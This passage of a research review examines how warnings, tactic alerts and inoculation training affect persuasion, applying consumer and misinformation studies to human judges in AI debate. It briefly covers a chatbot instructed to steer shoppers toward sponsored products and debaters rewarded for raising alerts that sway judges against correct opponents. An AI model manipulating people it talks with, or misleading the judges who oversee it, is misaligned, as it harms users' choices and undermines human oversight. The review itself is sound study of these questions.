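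A warning had much less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored products. Some participants were told at the start that the chatbot would promote certain products, and saw those products explicitly labeled "Sponsored". This reduced the share who chose a sponsored product only slightly, to 55.5%. People also did not seem to regret being persuaded. When offered cash instead, those the chatbot had tried to persuade valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without active persuasion. The result may differ from the policy experiment's because shoppers often have no firm view to defend. But the two experiments also differ in their warnings, their measures and what the chatbot was promoting, so it is hard to be sure.

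The wording of a warning may matter too. *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses* compared a warning that an advertisement was promotional with a warning that it was deceptive. Only the warning about deception made children more skeptical of the advertisement, which in turn reduced their desire for the product. But these children were no more aware than the others that the advertisement was meant to sell them something.

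Knowledge of persuasive intent can even help the persuader. Briñol and colleagues showed 118 psychology students six pictures of a girl running through a house and eating a new brand of yogurt. Some students were told that the pictures were an advertisement, and others that they were part of a study of how people understand stories. Some saw the pictures in order, and others saw them shuffled. Overall, the advertising label had no significant effect on opinions of the yogurt. But students who saw the shuffled pictures liked the yogurt more when they believed they were looking at an advertisement. Briñol and colleagues suggest that people used the label to interpret a confusing message, and thought of reasons to like the yogurt because they knew that advertisements give such reasons.

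Something similar could happen with Alice's sentence about "nominal modal stiffness" in the footbridge example. A judge who doesn't understand it but knows that Alice is arguing for keeping the bridge open may assume it supports her case.

### Differences between these audiences and a debate judge

A judge in an AI debate may have no opinion on the question and no personal stake in the answer. The research gives little reason to expect a general warning to have a strong effect on such a judge. Wood and Quinn attribute resistance largely to people defending attitudes they already hold, and this judge has none to defend. They found no significant difference in resistance based on how likely participants were to have an opinion in advance. But every message in the main analysis opposed the position that participants took, so this result is weak evidence about judges who have no position. A judge's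 desire to get the answer right might provide the motivation that personal consequences provided for the students, but the experiments varied personal consequences and so don't test this.

A judge may also need all her attention to follow the debate. In the experiments, the distracting task came between the warning and the message, but a long technical speech could have the same effect by leaving the judge no time to think of objections. If so, a warning would work least well in the debates where the judge most needs help.

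A warning about both debaters may affect one more than the other if the judge already leans toward one side. Suppose a judge thinks the footbridge is probably unsafe, and the organizers warn her that both Alice and Bob will try to persuade her. She has a reason to prepare objections to Alice, who disagrees with her, but not to Bob. The limited evidence on messages that people already agree with is consistent with this. In four studies that measured attitudes before people received such a message, warnings had no significant effect (d = −0.10). A warning that sounds neutral could therefore strengthen the judge's initial opinion, which would improve her verdict only if that opinion was right.

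The syntheses cannot settle the question because Wood and Quinn excluded messages that argued both sides, warnings that came after the message, and McGuire's inoculation experiments, in which the warning came with arguments about the issue. These exclusions made sense for a study of how people respond to a coming attack on their views, but they leave out most of what happens in a debate, where the judge hears the opposing case and a rival can often comment on a speech only after hearing it.

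The syntheses also don't show whether warnings make people more discerning. Wood and Quinn measured how much people's attitudes changed, and many of the topics were matters of opinion with no correct answer. If warnings made people more discerning, they should reduce the influence of weak arguments more than that of strong ones. Wood and Quinn found that the strength of a message's arguments made no significant difference to the warning's effect. With only 17 studies, they could easily have missed a difference, but the result is what one would expect if warnings mainly make people harder to persuade.

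*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* deals with a situation closer to debate, a public discussion between defenders of a scientific position and people who deny it. The proposed forewarning explains the false-balance effect, in which giving both sides equal room makes the evidence seem more evenly divided than it is. The hypothesis is that people who read this explanation before the discussion will be less influenced by the denial. Such a warning could improve accuracy because its writer already knows which side has the evidence, but the organizers of an AI debate usually don't know this.

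## What people do once they recognize a tactic

A listener who is warned only that a speaker means to persuade has to work out which parts of the message serve that purpose. An alert that names a technique, such as Bob's complaint that Alice's phrase about stiffness is jargon, points to a specific part. The listener still has to decide why Alice used the phrase, whether that was fair, and how to respond. The persuasion knowledge model describes these decisions. Consumer researchers have tested it mostly with shoppers and advertisements, and they often count anything a seller does to persuade as a tactic, even offering a good reason. Some of their tactics would therefore be legitimate arguments in a debate.

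### The persuasion knowledge model

Amna Kirmani and Margaret Campbell review Friestad and Wright's model in a chapter of *Social Psychology of Consumer Behavior*. They describe persuasion as an encounter between an agent, who is trying to persuade, and a target, who has her own goals. The target draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject, such as how cameras differ. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, such as that a certain salesperson knows cameras well. Persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about how well a technique works and whether it is fair.

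A person who lacks one kind of knowledge has to rely on the others. A structural engineer would know what "nominal modal stiffness" means and hardly need to think about Alice's reasons for saying it. A judge who knows nothing about bridges can only consider what sort of debater Alice is and why debaters use jargon. Judges in many AI debates will be in this position.

People acquire persuasion knowledge gradually. Young children tend to take what others do at face value, and they begin to consider a persuader's underlying motive only at around 11. Adults keep learning. For example, a customer who meets several salespeople who all stress how much they have in common with her may conclude that this is a way of selling things. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. When the next salesperson mentions a shared hobby, she no longer takes it as small talk, even if the words are the same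 as before. An alert is meant to produce the same change with a single sentence. Kirmani and Campbell's review cites experiments by Williams, Fitzsimons and Block in which reading an article that described an action as a persuasion tactic could be enough to make people see it as one.

In the model, persuasion knowledge need not be accurate. A customer who believes a remark is a sales technique will respond to it as one, whether or not the salesperson meant it that way. Likewise, a judge who believes a false alert should respond as she would to a true one.

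The model predicts that people who recognize persuasion will cope with it in a way that serves their own goals, which does not necessarily mean rejecting it. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a summary of the original article, lists several of these goals, including forming valid attitudes about the topic, forming valid attitudes about the agent, and becoming better at dealing with persuasion. A shopper who needs a camera may know that the salesperson wants a sale and still want the salesperson's help.

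In earlier research that included a six-week diary study of 36 business students, Kirmani and Campbell identified 15 strategies people use when someone tries to sell them something. In some, the customer acts as a sentry, for instance by researching cars before visiting a dealer. In others, the customer is a seeker, who asks questions to test whether the salesperson knows the product, or explains what she needs so that the salesperson will look for it.

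One sentry strategy is to bring a companion, who may know more about the product or have more attention to spare for spotting unwanted persuasion. A rival debater does something similar for a judge. But the customer chooses a companion who is on her side, whereas the debater is also trying to persuade the judge, as a salesperson from a competing shop would.

### From recognition to response

Suppose a salesperson tells a customer that the more expensive of two dresses looks better on her. She may recognize the compliment as a common sales technique, but she still has to infer whether the salesperson wants a larger sale or means it. Even if she suspects a sales motive, she may consider the compliment an acceptable part of selling. She then chooses a response, which might be to leave, ask a friend, or buy the dress because she agrees. People probably don't go through these steps in strict order,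 but recognizing a technique can fail to change the outcome at any of them.

Inferring a motive takes mental effort. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) compared observers who had nothing else to do with customers who were busy dealing with a salesperson. When the salesperson's ulterior motive was easy to see, both groups used it in judging the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the busy customers were less likely to think of it and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did.

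A judge following a technical debate may be as busy as these customers. She knows both debaters want to win, but she may have no attention left to ask which sentences serve that motive at the expense of the truth. An alert could help by connecting the motive to a particular sentence for her.

Many features of a message lead people to suspect an ulterior motive. Kirmani and Campbell's review lists flattery, rhetorical questions, sources with a stake in the matter and incomplete comparisons. It also lists negative comparisons, in which an advertiser says a competitor's product is worse. Bob's alert about Alice is a negative comparison, so a judge with good persuasion knowledge may become suspicious of Bob.

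Judging whether a technique is appropriate is different from judging whether it supports the conclusion. The review describes a 1997 study by Shiv, Edell and Payne of negatively framed advertisements, such as a claim that one telephone company had over twice as many network outages as another. When people thought carefully about such advertisements, they could decide that they were inappropriate and become less likely to choose the brand. Yet the difference in outages, if true, is a good reason to prefer the company with fewer. A debate judge can make the same mistake by marking down a correct refutation for being harsh.

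People can also take a visible effort to persuade as a good sign. They tend to assume that a company that spends heavily on advertising is confident in its product, until the spending seems excessive and they begin to wonder what is wrong with the product.

The effect of recognizing a tactic also depends on what people already think of the persuader. Ahluwalia and Burnkrant (2004) studied rhetorical questions in advertising. Among people who scored high on a test of persuasion knowledge, noticing the questions made the message more persuasive to those who already liked the company and less persuasive to those who disliked it. People with low scores showed no such difference. If debate judges respond the same way, an alert about Alice's technique will hurt her most with judges who already distrust her, and might even help her with judges who admire her. However, the test consists of six statements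 such as "I can see through sales gimmicks", so it measures people's confidence at least as much as their skill.

### Who becomes suspicious

In *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, Kirmani and Zhu (2007) tested whether a person's frame of mind affects how readily they see manipulation. They relied on regulatory focus theory, which holds that people who think of their goals as hopes look for gains, while people who think of them as duties guard against losses. In the first study, 129 students wrote down either hopes and dreams or duties and obligations, then saw an advertisement for a digital camera called Calan. The ad cited a study in which consumers rated the camera's pictures better than competitors' pictures.

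The advertisement had three versions. The first attributed the study to *Consumer Reports*, an independent magazine, and named the competing brands, such as Canon and Kodak. The second cited *Consumer Reports* but compared Calan only with "the leading brand", so a reader might wonder why the advertiser hadn't named that brand. The third made the same vague comparison and attributed the study to Calan itself. The table shows the students' average attitude toward the brand on a 7-point scale, where higher is more favorable.

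| Source of the study and comparison | Students who wrote about hopes | Students who wrote about duties |
|---|---|---|
| *Consumer Reports*, brands named | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| *Consumer Reports*, "the leading brand" | 4.41 | 3.23 |
| Calan, "the leading brand" | 2.89 | 3.21 |

Both groups were suspicious of the company's own study, and neither was suspicious when an independent source named the competing brands. They differed only over the ambiguous version, with a gap corresponding to a d of about 0.8. The duty group therefore needed less evidence to suspect manipulation, rather than being hostile to advertising in general. This resembles a threshold shift in signal detection theory. Such a shift improves judgment only if vague comparisons are usually misleading. Kirmani and Zhu could not test this, because nobody can say whether Calan really took better pictures.

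The duty group did not think significantly more about the advertisement than the hope group did. But when the claim was ambiguous, students in the duty group wrote down an average of 1.00 thoughts about the advertiser's motives or the honesty of its claims, compared with 0.17 in the hope group.

In the second study, all 82 students saw the ambiguous version. Beforehand, in what looked like an unrelated task, half read a news article about a chief executive who had fabricated financial figures, and the others read about a new concept car. Among students who had written about hopes, the fraud article lowered the average attitude toward Calan from 3.55 to 2.42, a d of about 1.1. Among those who had written about duties, ratings were low with either article (2.46 and 2.03), and the difference could have been due to chance.

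The article about fraud had nothing to do with Calan, cameras or advertising, so it gave the students no good reason to think less of the product. An accusation against one of Alice's statements could presumably reduce trust in her other statements in the same way, or even in Bob's. Each group had only about 20 students, and Kirmani and Zhu did not test the fraud article with the advertisement that named the competing brands. Suspicious students might have trusted that advertisement, as the duty group did in the first study.

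The second study also suggests that vigilance affects whether people see a claim as manipulative more than how much they object to manipulation. Students in the duty and hope groups were about equally offended by the idea of a company using manipulation. But without the fraud article, the duty group rated the camera claim 4.57 out of 7 for manipulation, while the hope group rated it only 3.30.

### When recognition raises trust

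*Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) reports four studies in which thinking about a persuader's technique could make people trust the persuader more. This challenges researchers' usual assumption that thinking about techniques makes people more skeptical. Isaac and Grayson argue that their results fit the original model, since people's beliefs about persuasion can include beliefs about which techniques are a sign of honesty.

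Researchers first asked more than 400 consumers about 20 advertising and sales techniques, according to Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017). Some consumers rated each technique on six positive and six negative traits, and others picked the word that described it best. The journalist Zach Schonbrun reports that 13 of the 20 drew favorable responses. Consumers most trusted promises to match competitors' prices and to refund customers who did not like the product. They least trusted offers "for a limited time" and comparisons between the product and something unrelated, such as a precious jewel.

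In a later experiment, Isaac and Grayson used advertisements for headphones. They asked some participants to consider why the company might have chosen its advertising approach, and others to think about what they look for in headphones. Participants who thought about the approach judged the advertisement more favorably than the others did when it quoted good reviews from industry experts, but not when it used paid actors to give testimonials.

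The same prompt had different effects on a technique that gives people a reason and one that does not, which is more encouraging for debate than a general fall in trust would be. Expert reviews are evidence about the quality of headphones, though a company can quote them selectively, while a paid actor's enthusiasm is almost no evidence at all. The participants seem to have used their persuasion knowledge to distinguish the two techniques, which is close to what a debate judge has to do. However, the experiment measured opinions of advertisements and did not check whether the better-liked ones were more accurate.

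Grayson suggests that people trust techniques such as price matching because they are easier to verify than, say, a celebrity's claim to drink a certain brand of coffee. In the footbridge debate, Alice's appeal to the May inspection report is also a technique for persuading the judge. If the judge can read the report, recognizing that Alice chose it for effect is no reason to trust it less, although the judge should still ask what has happened since May.

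The prompt in the headphone experiment invited people to think about the company's reasons without implying that they were bad. In much of the earlier research, experimenters instead reminded participants that marketers try to manipulate them. *Priming Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2020) compared such one-sided prompts with balanced ones, which mention both good and bad motives, in three experiments with over 2,500 participants. The two kinds could affect skepticism differently. Some of the suspicion in the older literature may therefore come from how experimenters raised the subject rather than from recognition. Bob has no reason to give a balanced account of Alice's motives, so his alerts will resemble the one-sided prompts.

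### Average effects and their spread

Suspicion is still the more common result. In *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, a meta-analysis of research since the persuasion knowledge model appeared, Eisend and Tarrahi (2021) report that in most studies persuasion knowledge increased coping responses and led to less favorable evaluations of what marketers did, though the findings vary considerably.

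One kind of alert is a label on sponsored content, which is paid advertising that looks like ordinary media content, such as a blog post about a product that the blogger received for free. Regulators in Europe and the United States want publishers to use these labels. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 473 effects from 61 papers and 57 data sets that compared people who saw a label with people who did not.

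They report correlations, which the table also shows converted to d, assuming equal group sizes. A positive number means that the label increased the response.

| Response | Correlation | Approximate d | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.26 | 0.53 | 50 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.26 | 0.53 | 63 |
| Resistance, such as skepticism or feeling deceived | 0.11 | 0.22 | 32 |
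| Credibility of the source or message | −0.13 | −0.27 | 82 |
| Attitude toward the brand | −0.11 | −0.22 | 89 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favor the brand | −0.02 | −0.05 | 66 |

Labels have a medium effect on whether people recognize an advertisement and a small negative effect on what they think of the brand. Eisend and colleagues detected no effect on what people intend to do. If half of an audience would like the brand without a label, the effect on brand attitudes (d = −0.22) would reduce that share to about 41%.

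The results vary widely around these averages. Chance accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the brand attitude results, by a standard calculation from Eisend and colleagues' figures. Some of the rest depends on the audience. Labels greatly increased recognition of advertising among adults but hardly changed it among children and adolescents, and they lowered only adults' opinion of the brand. Labels shown after the content affected brand attitude more than other labels did, and the harm to brands has diminished over the years.

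Labels that stated the intent to persuade correlated more strongly with understanding that intent (0.45) than other labels did (0.20). They did not reduce liking for the brand significantly more than other labels, though this comparison rests on only 11 effects. A more explicit alert may therefore improve people's understanding without much changing their conclusions.

Eisend and colleagues also estimated a path model, a set of linked equations that traces how one response leads to another. It separates recognizing something as advertising from understanding that it is meant to persuade. People who recognized the advertising remembered the brand better (a standardized effect of 0.36) but liked it about as much as people who did not (−0.02). People who understood the persuasive intent liked the brand less (−0.33). In this model, recognizing content as advertising lowers liking for the brand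 only when people also think about the content's purpose.

The experimenters randomized who saw a label but could not control who understood the intent. People who already dislike a brand may be quicker to see a sales motive, which would produce the same correlation. The link between recognition and understanding also rests on only four effects. The model is a plausible account of the process, but the evidence for the effects of the labels themselves is stronger.

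Isaac and Calder conclude that researchers have shown many effects of persuasion knowledge but still need to explain them. They see promise in dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Such a theory might explain why the busy customers missed a motive that observers noticed, while an unrelated news story made students suspicious of a camera. Noticing a subtle motive would take deliberate thought, and general suspicion would not. Until researchers test this, it is hard to predict whether an alert in a new setting will help people notice a subtle motive or only make them generally suspicious.

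### Defaults that people know about

Some influences, such as defaults, contain no claim for people to argue against. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, and people tend to stay with it. For example, more employees save for retirement when their employer enrolls them automatically. Critics have suggested that defaults work only as long as people don't notice them.

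In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this with Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical treatment a person would want if they were dying and unable to speak for themselves. It asked about five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. The researchers randomly gave some participants a form with the answers already checked to decline these treatments in favor of comfort, and others a form with the answers already checked to prolong life. To choose differently, participants had to check another option and initial it.

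The researchers told some participants before they began that the study was about defaults, explained what a default is, and described both versions of the form. The others learned this only after they had finished. Everyone then filled in the directive again on a form with nothing checked. The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| When participants chose | Comfort default | Prolonging default | Difference |
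|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet informed | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, informed beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Blank second form, informed after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

People who knew about the default still followed it to some extent. Telling them beforehand seems to have removed a little over two-fifths of its effect, and Loewenstein and colleagues also conclude that this weakened the default's influence without eliminating it. When the five treatments were considered separately, the default effect in the informed group was statistically significant only for dialysis. People who found out afterwards could easily undo the influence, since they had to fill in the blank form anyway, but most of the difference between the groups remained.

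The directive also contained a general question about whether the person's goal was to live longer or to avoid suffering. More than three-quarters chose to avoid suffering, whichever default they had and whether or not they knew about it. Most people evidently had a firm opinion on this question, so the default had little effect. They were less sure about particular treatments, and the default influenced those choices even when they knew about it.

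A participant who wants to correct for a default has to guess what she would have chosen without it, which she can't observe. The default may also affect how she thinks about the options, for instance by bringing to mind reasons for the one already checked, and these will seem like her own. A debate judge has the same difficulty with jargon or a confident tone. Bob can tell her that Alice's phrasing is designed to impress, but she still won't know how much it has raised her opinion of Alice's case, so she may correct too little or too much.

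The experiment only partly tests what happens when people learn that somebody is trying to steer them. The researchers told participants that the defaults had been assigned at random, so participants had no motive to resent and no reason to see the default as advice. Loewenstein and colleagues conjecture that the default would have had even more influence if participants had heard that policymakers chose it because they thought it best. It might have had less influence on people who distrusted the policymakers. The study also lacked a group whose first form had no default, so it cannot show how close informed people came to the choices they would have made without one.

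### From shoppers to debate judges

The model allows for people whose goal is an accurate opinion, so it should apply to a judge who wants the right answer. Some findings probably carry over with little change. A judge will need spare attention to work out what a debater is trying to do, and she will suspect manipulation more readily in some moods than in others. She may also trust a technique more after thinking about it, if it lets her check the facts.

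Most of the consumer experiments measured how much people liked a brand, so they rarely show whether anyone's judgment became more accurate. If a person likes a camera less after noticing a vague comparison, researchers can't tell whether that person has corrected an error or made one without knowing how good the camera is.

In the path model, understanding the seller's intent was associated with a lower opinion of the brand, while recognition alone had almost no effect on liking. A debate judge already knows that Alice and Bob each want to win, so she can learn only which technique Alice is using from an alert. An alert may therefore affect a judge less than a disclosure affects a consumer, unless it convinces her that Alice has been dishonest.

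Finally, a shopper who distrusts an advertisement can keep her money, but a judge has to choose one of the debaters, so any doubt about Alice's case helps Bob. If an alert damaged Alice's case by as much as a label damages a brand, about 0.22 standard deviations, and left Bob's untouched, Alice would win about 44% of evenly matched debates instead of 50%, by the forced-choice formula. The effect is modest, but a debater rewarded for winning would have good reason to raise such alerts, even against an opponent who was right.

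## Teaching people to recognize a technique in advance

An alert during a speech helps only if somebody notices the tactic and points it out in time. Inoculation prepares people in advance to recognize a bad argument or a technique for themselves. There is good evidence that it teaches people to recognize techniques, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes their judgments more accurate or only makes them less trusting.

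### McGuire's experiments

McGuire studied what he called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone has heard an argument against them. One example is that people should brush their teeth after every meal if they can. He expected such beliefs to be easy to overturn, much as someone raised in a germ-free room would easily catch an infection. People have no practice defending a truism and see no need for it.

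McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis prepared students for an attack on a truism in one of two ways. Some students read a supportive defense, which gave arguments for the truism. Others read a refutational defense, which mentioned a few objections and explained why they were wrong. The students later read an essay attacking the truism. Those who had read only supportive arguments lost nearly as much of their belief as students with no preparation, while those who had read the refuted objections kept considerably more. McGuire attributed this to people paying little attention to arguments for something they consider obvious. He predicted that supportive arguments would become useful once refuted objections had shown people that the belief could be attacked.

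In inoculation theory, the treatment has two parts. Threat, the realization that one's belief is vulnerable, motivates people to prepare a defense, and the refutation of objections to the belief gives them material for it. The objections have to be strong enough to cause some concern but too weak to persuade people by themselves.

McGuire and Papageorgis found that students who had read refutations of some arguments against a truism also resisted new arguments against it. The refutations had not answered these new arguments, which suggests that the threat had led students to think of defenses of their own. In another experiment, the researchers warned some students that an attack was coming. The warning made the defenses more effective. It most helped defenses that gave arguments for the truism, presumably because reading refuted objections already alerts people to a possible attack.

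In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains published a meta-analysis of 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculated people resisted the later attack more than people who received nothing (d = 0.43) and more than people who read only supportive arguments (d = 0.22). If half of unprepared people side with an attack, an effect of 0.43 would reduce that share to about a third. Refutations protected people about equally well whether the attack used the refuted arguments or different ones. But resistance did not increase significantly when people felt more threatened, so the meta-analysis did not confirm McGuire's explanation of why inoculation works.

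The average of 0.43 is hardly larger than the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for warnings without refutation. The two sets of experiments used different topics, messages and delays, so the difference of 0.05 doesn't reliably measure what refutation adds. A fair comparison needs one experiment that includes both treatments.

McGuire's results also provide little evidence about accuracy. He counted any resistance as a success, which is reasonable when everybody has good reason to hold the belief. But the same treatment could protect a false belief equally well if the person preparing the defense chose weak versions of the true objections.

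### Learning to spot false authority

Refuting an argument in advance requires knowing what the speaker will argue. The organizers of an AI debate rarely know this, but they may be able to predict some of the debaters' techniques. An appeal to false authority looks much the same in a debate about bridges as in one about medicine, so a single lesson might cover both.

Sagarin, Cialdini, Rice and Serna (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught students to recognize false authority in advertisements. The students learned that an authority should count only if the person is a real expert, rather than a model who looks like one, and has expertise relevant to the product. They read comments applying this rule to a set of advertisements and then judged others. In the first study, the training made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate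 authorities more persuasive, whereas general suspicion would have made both less persuasive. In the second study, the effect extended to advertisements the students had not seen in training and was still present some days later, outside the laboratory.

The third study examined why people might learn the rule and still fail to use it. Most people think advertising influences others more than themselves, so they may assume a lesson about deceptive advertisements is meant for somebody else. Sagarin and colleagues told some students that they were vulnerable. They had others judge an advertisement that used a false authority, then pointed out that anyone who had found it even slightly convincing had been fooled. The students who saw that they had been fooled became the most resistant, while only telling students that they were vulnerable had little effect.

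This fits McGuire's idea that people who feel safe don't prepare. It seems to conflict with Quinn and Wood's advice that a warning should not imply that the listener is gullible, but they were worried that people with no defense might agree with a speaker early to avoid looking foolish. Sagarin and colleagues' students had just learned a rule that would keep them from being fooled again, so they had a better way to protect their self-respect.

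Debate organizers could easily give judges a similar lesson. They could have judges decide a practice debate with a known answer, show them which side was right, and then point out the invented expert or needless jargon that had won them over. The lesson would also have to include practice debates in which the side with the real expert was right, or judges might learn to distrust every expert, which is not what Sagarin and colleagues taught. Their studies measured whether students followed the rule about authorities, not whether the products were any good, so any gain in accuracy depends on the rule being sound.

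### Short videos about manipulation techniques

A lesson that takes a whole experimental session cannot reach many people. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested videos of about 90 seconds, each on one technique. The techniques were emotionally manipulative language, incoherence (arguments that contradict each other), false dichotomies (presenting two options as if there were no others), scapegoating and ad hominem attacks (targeting the speaker instead of the argument). Each video warned viewers about the technique, explained what was wrong with it and gave harmless, humorous examples, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

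Across five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one. They then saw ten invented social media posts. For each post, they were randomly assigned either a version that used the technique or a neutral version of similar content and length. They rated how manipulative and how trustworthy the post was, how confident they were about spotting manipulation, and how willing they would be to share the post.

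For recognition, trust and sharing, the researchers calculated the difference between each person's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. The table shows how much the videos increased that difference, as an effect size d. The confidence column covers only manipulative posts.

| Technique in the video | Recognition | Confidence | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
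| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos improved recognition by about 0.50 on average, but trust by only 0.21 and willingness to share by 0.17. Eisend and colleagues found a similar pattern for labels on sponsored content, which greatly improved recognition of advertising but changed opinions of the brand much less. When Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the experiment on emotional language a year later, the effects were larger (0.67, 0.44 and 0.34), though recognition again improved the most.

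Gains in confidence did not closely match gains in skill. The video on incoherence made people much better at recognizing the technique but barely more confident. The video on scapegoating raised their confidence by 0.35 but had no significant effect on how they distributed their trust. A judge who has watched such a video may therefore overestimate how well it protects her.

The gap between recognition and trust is not necessarily a failure, because some of the manipulative posts made no false claim. A person can notice loaded language in a post and still reasonably believe it. But this also means that the experiments measured how well people told manipulative posts from neutral ones, not how well they told true claims from false ones.

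A field test on YouTube also measured recognition. It ran two of the videos as advertisements, and about 967,000 users watched one of them. Within a day, some of these users saw a headline and chose which technique it contained from four possible answers. The researchers compared 11,432 of their answers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video. The viewers did slightly better, by 0.09 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions. If about half of the other users answered correctly, that would be a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The effect size was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having.

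A much shorter video produced a larger gain on Instagram. van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed 375,597 British users a 19-second video about emotionally manipulative content. In a quiz built into the app, people who had received the video were 21 percentage points better than a control group at identifying manipulation in a headline. They were also more likely to click on a link to learn more. However, only 806 people took the quiz, and they may have paid more attention to the video than most users did.

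In the first study of *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed 1,583 people either a control video or one on polarization, conspiracy theories or fake experts. All three inoculation videos improved detection of manipulative content without changing how people saw other content, but only the polarization video significantly improved people's ability to tell the two apart. These results are compatible because a difference between two ratings varies more by chance than either rating does, so a study may detect a change in one rating and miss the change in the difference. For debate, it is a little disappointing that the fake experts video didn't clearly improve people's ability to tell manipulative content from other content.

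Lessons about techniques may also make judges distrust honest alerts. When Bob says that Alice is trying to mislead the judge, he is criticizing her and not just her argument. A judge who has just watched a video about ad hominem attacks might count that against him, even if he is right.

### More discrimination or more suspicion

Games give people more practice than videos do. In Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player is a fake-news producer trying to gain followers without losing credibility. To win, the player has to use six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language, conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. Go Viral! takes about five minutes and covers the use of fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories in COVID-19 misinformation. In early evaluations, players rated fake news as less reliable after playing.

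*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzes data from five papers about these games. It measures discrimination by how often a player rates a true headline above a fake one. Its measure of response bias runs from −1 for someone who always accepts headlines to 1 for someone who always rejects them. The table shows average scores before and after playing in several of the studies, with Tetris players as the comparison groups.

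| Group | Discrimination before | Discrimination after | Response bias before | Response bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 13,564 players | 88% | 91% | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, 96 players | 73% | 75% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Tetris, 102 players | 70% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, 1,771 players | 89% | 90% | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, 151 players | 86% | 89% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Tetris, 235 players | 84% | 86% | 0.08 | 0.11 |

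Players of the fake-news games consistently became more reluctant to accept headlines. Their ability to tell real headlines from fake ones improved much less, and some of that improvement probably didn't come from the games. The 151 people who played Go Viral! gained three percentage points, but the 235 who played Tetris gained two. Since Tetris doesn't teach people about fake news, the headlines in the second test may have been easier.

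The largest study has a different weakness. The researchers made up its three fake headlines, while its two true ones reported events that many players would have known about. Players already rated the true headlines as very reliable before the game, so the study could hardly detect a change in their trust in less familiar true news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games did not improve players' ability to tell true headlines from fake ones where the two were comparable.

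Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) obtained a similar result with new data in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*. Canadian undergraduates who played the game became more likely to reject headlines, but their ability to tell true headlines from false ones changed little, if at all. They point out that the game may have made every headline seem less true, or players may have used the rating scale differently while believing the headlines as much as before. The second explanation would be less worrying for public trust, but it would also mean that the game had changed players' ratings without changing their beliefs.

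One exception was a study of 1,002 Indian participants, whose discrimination improved considerably after they played Bad News (d = 0.45). They all saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets in the opposite order. They found no significant change in discrimination (d = 0.04) or response bias (d = 0.10). Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably, but not a very small one.

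Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure people's ability to tell good content from bad. Many subtract the average rating of bad items from the average rating of good ones, as Roozenbeek and colleagues did with their videos. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) explain that this difference can change when only people's thresholds for accepting an item have changed. Suppose a trusting judge accepts 95% of sound messages and 79% of unsound ones, a gap of 16 points. After a warning, the judge accepts 66% and 33%, a gap of 33 points. But d', which measures discrimination separately from the threshold, is about 0.84 in both cases, so the judge has become more cautious but no better at telling the messages apart.

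Researchers who support inoculation have replied with an analysis that avoids this problem. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, with no increase in response bias. If this finding is right, inoculation improves judgment without the loss of trust that the earlier reanalysis found.

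In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford cautions that the 33 experiments all come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake news with unrealistically clear signs of being fake, adding more of them does not remove it. He also cites an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), which found that people became more skeptical but no better at telling true information from false. He still considers the new analysis strong enough to move his view toward inoculation being effective. Another synthesis of individual data, covering 30 experiments and 30,530 people, reached the opposite conclusion to Simchon and colleagues. It found that inoculation and media literacy training did not change how well people told true information from false, and made them more likely to call information false.

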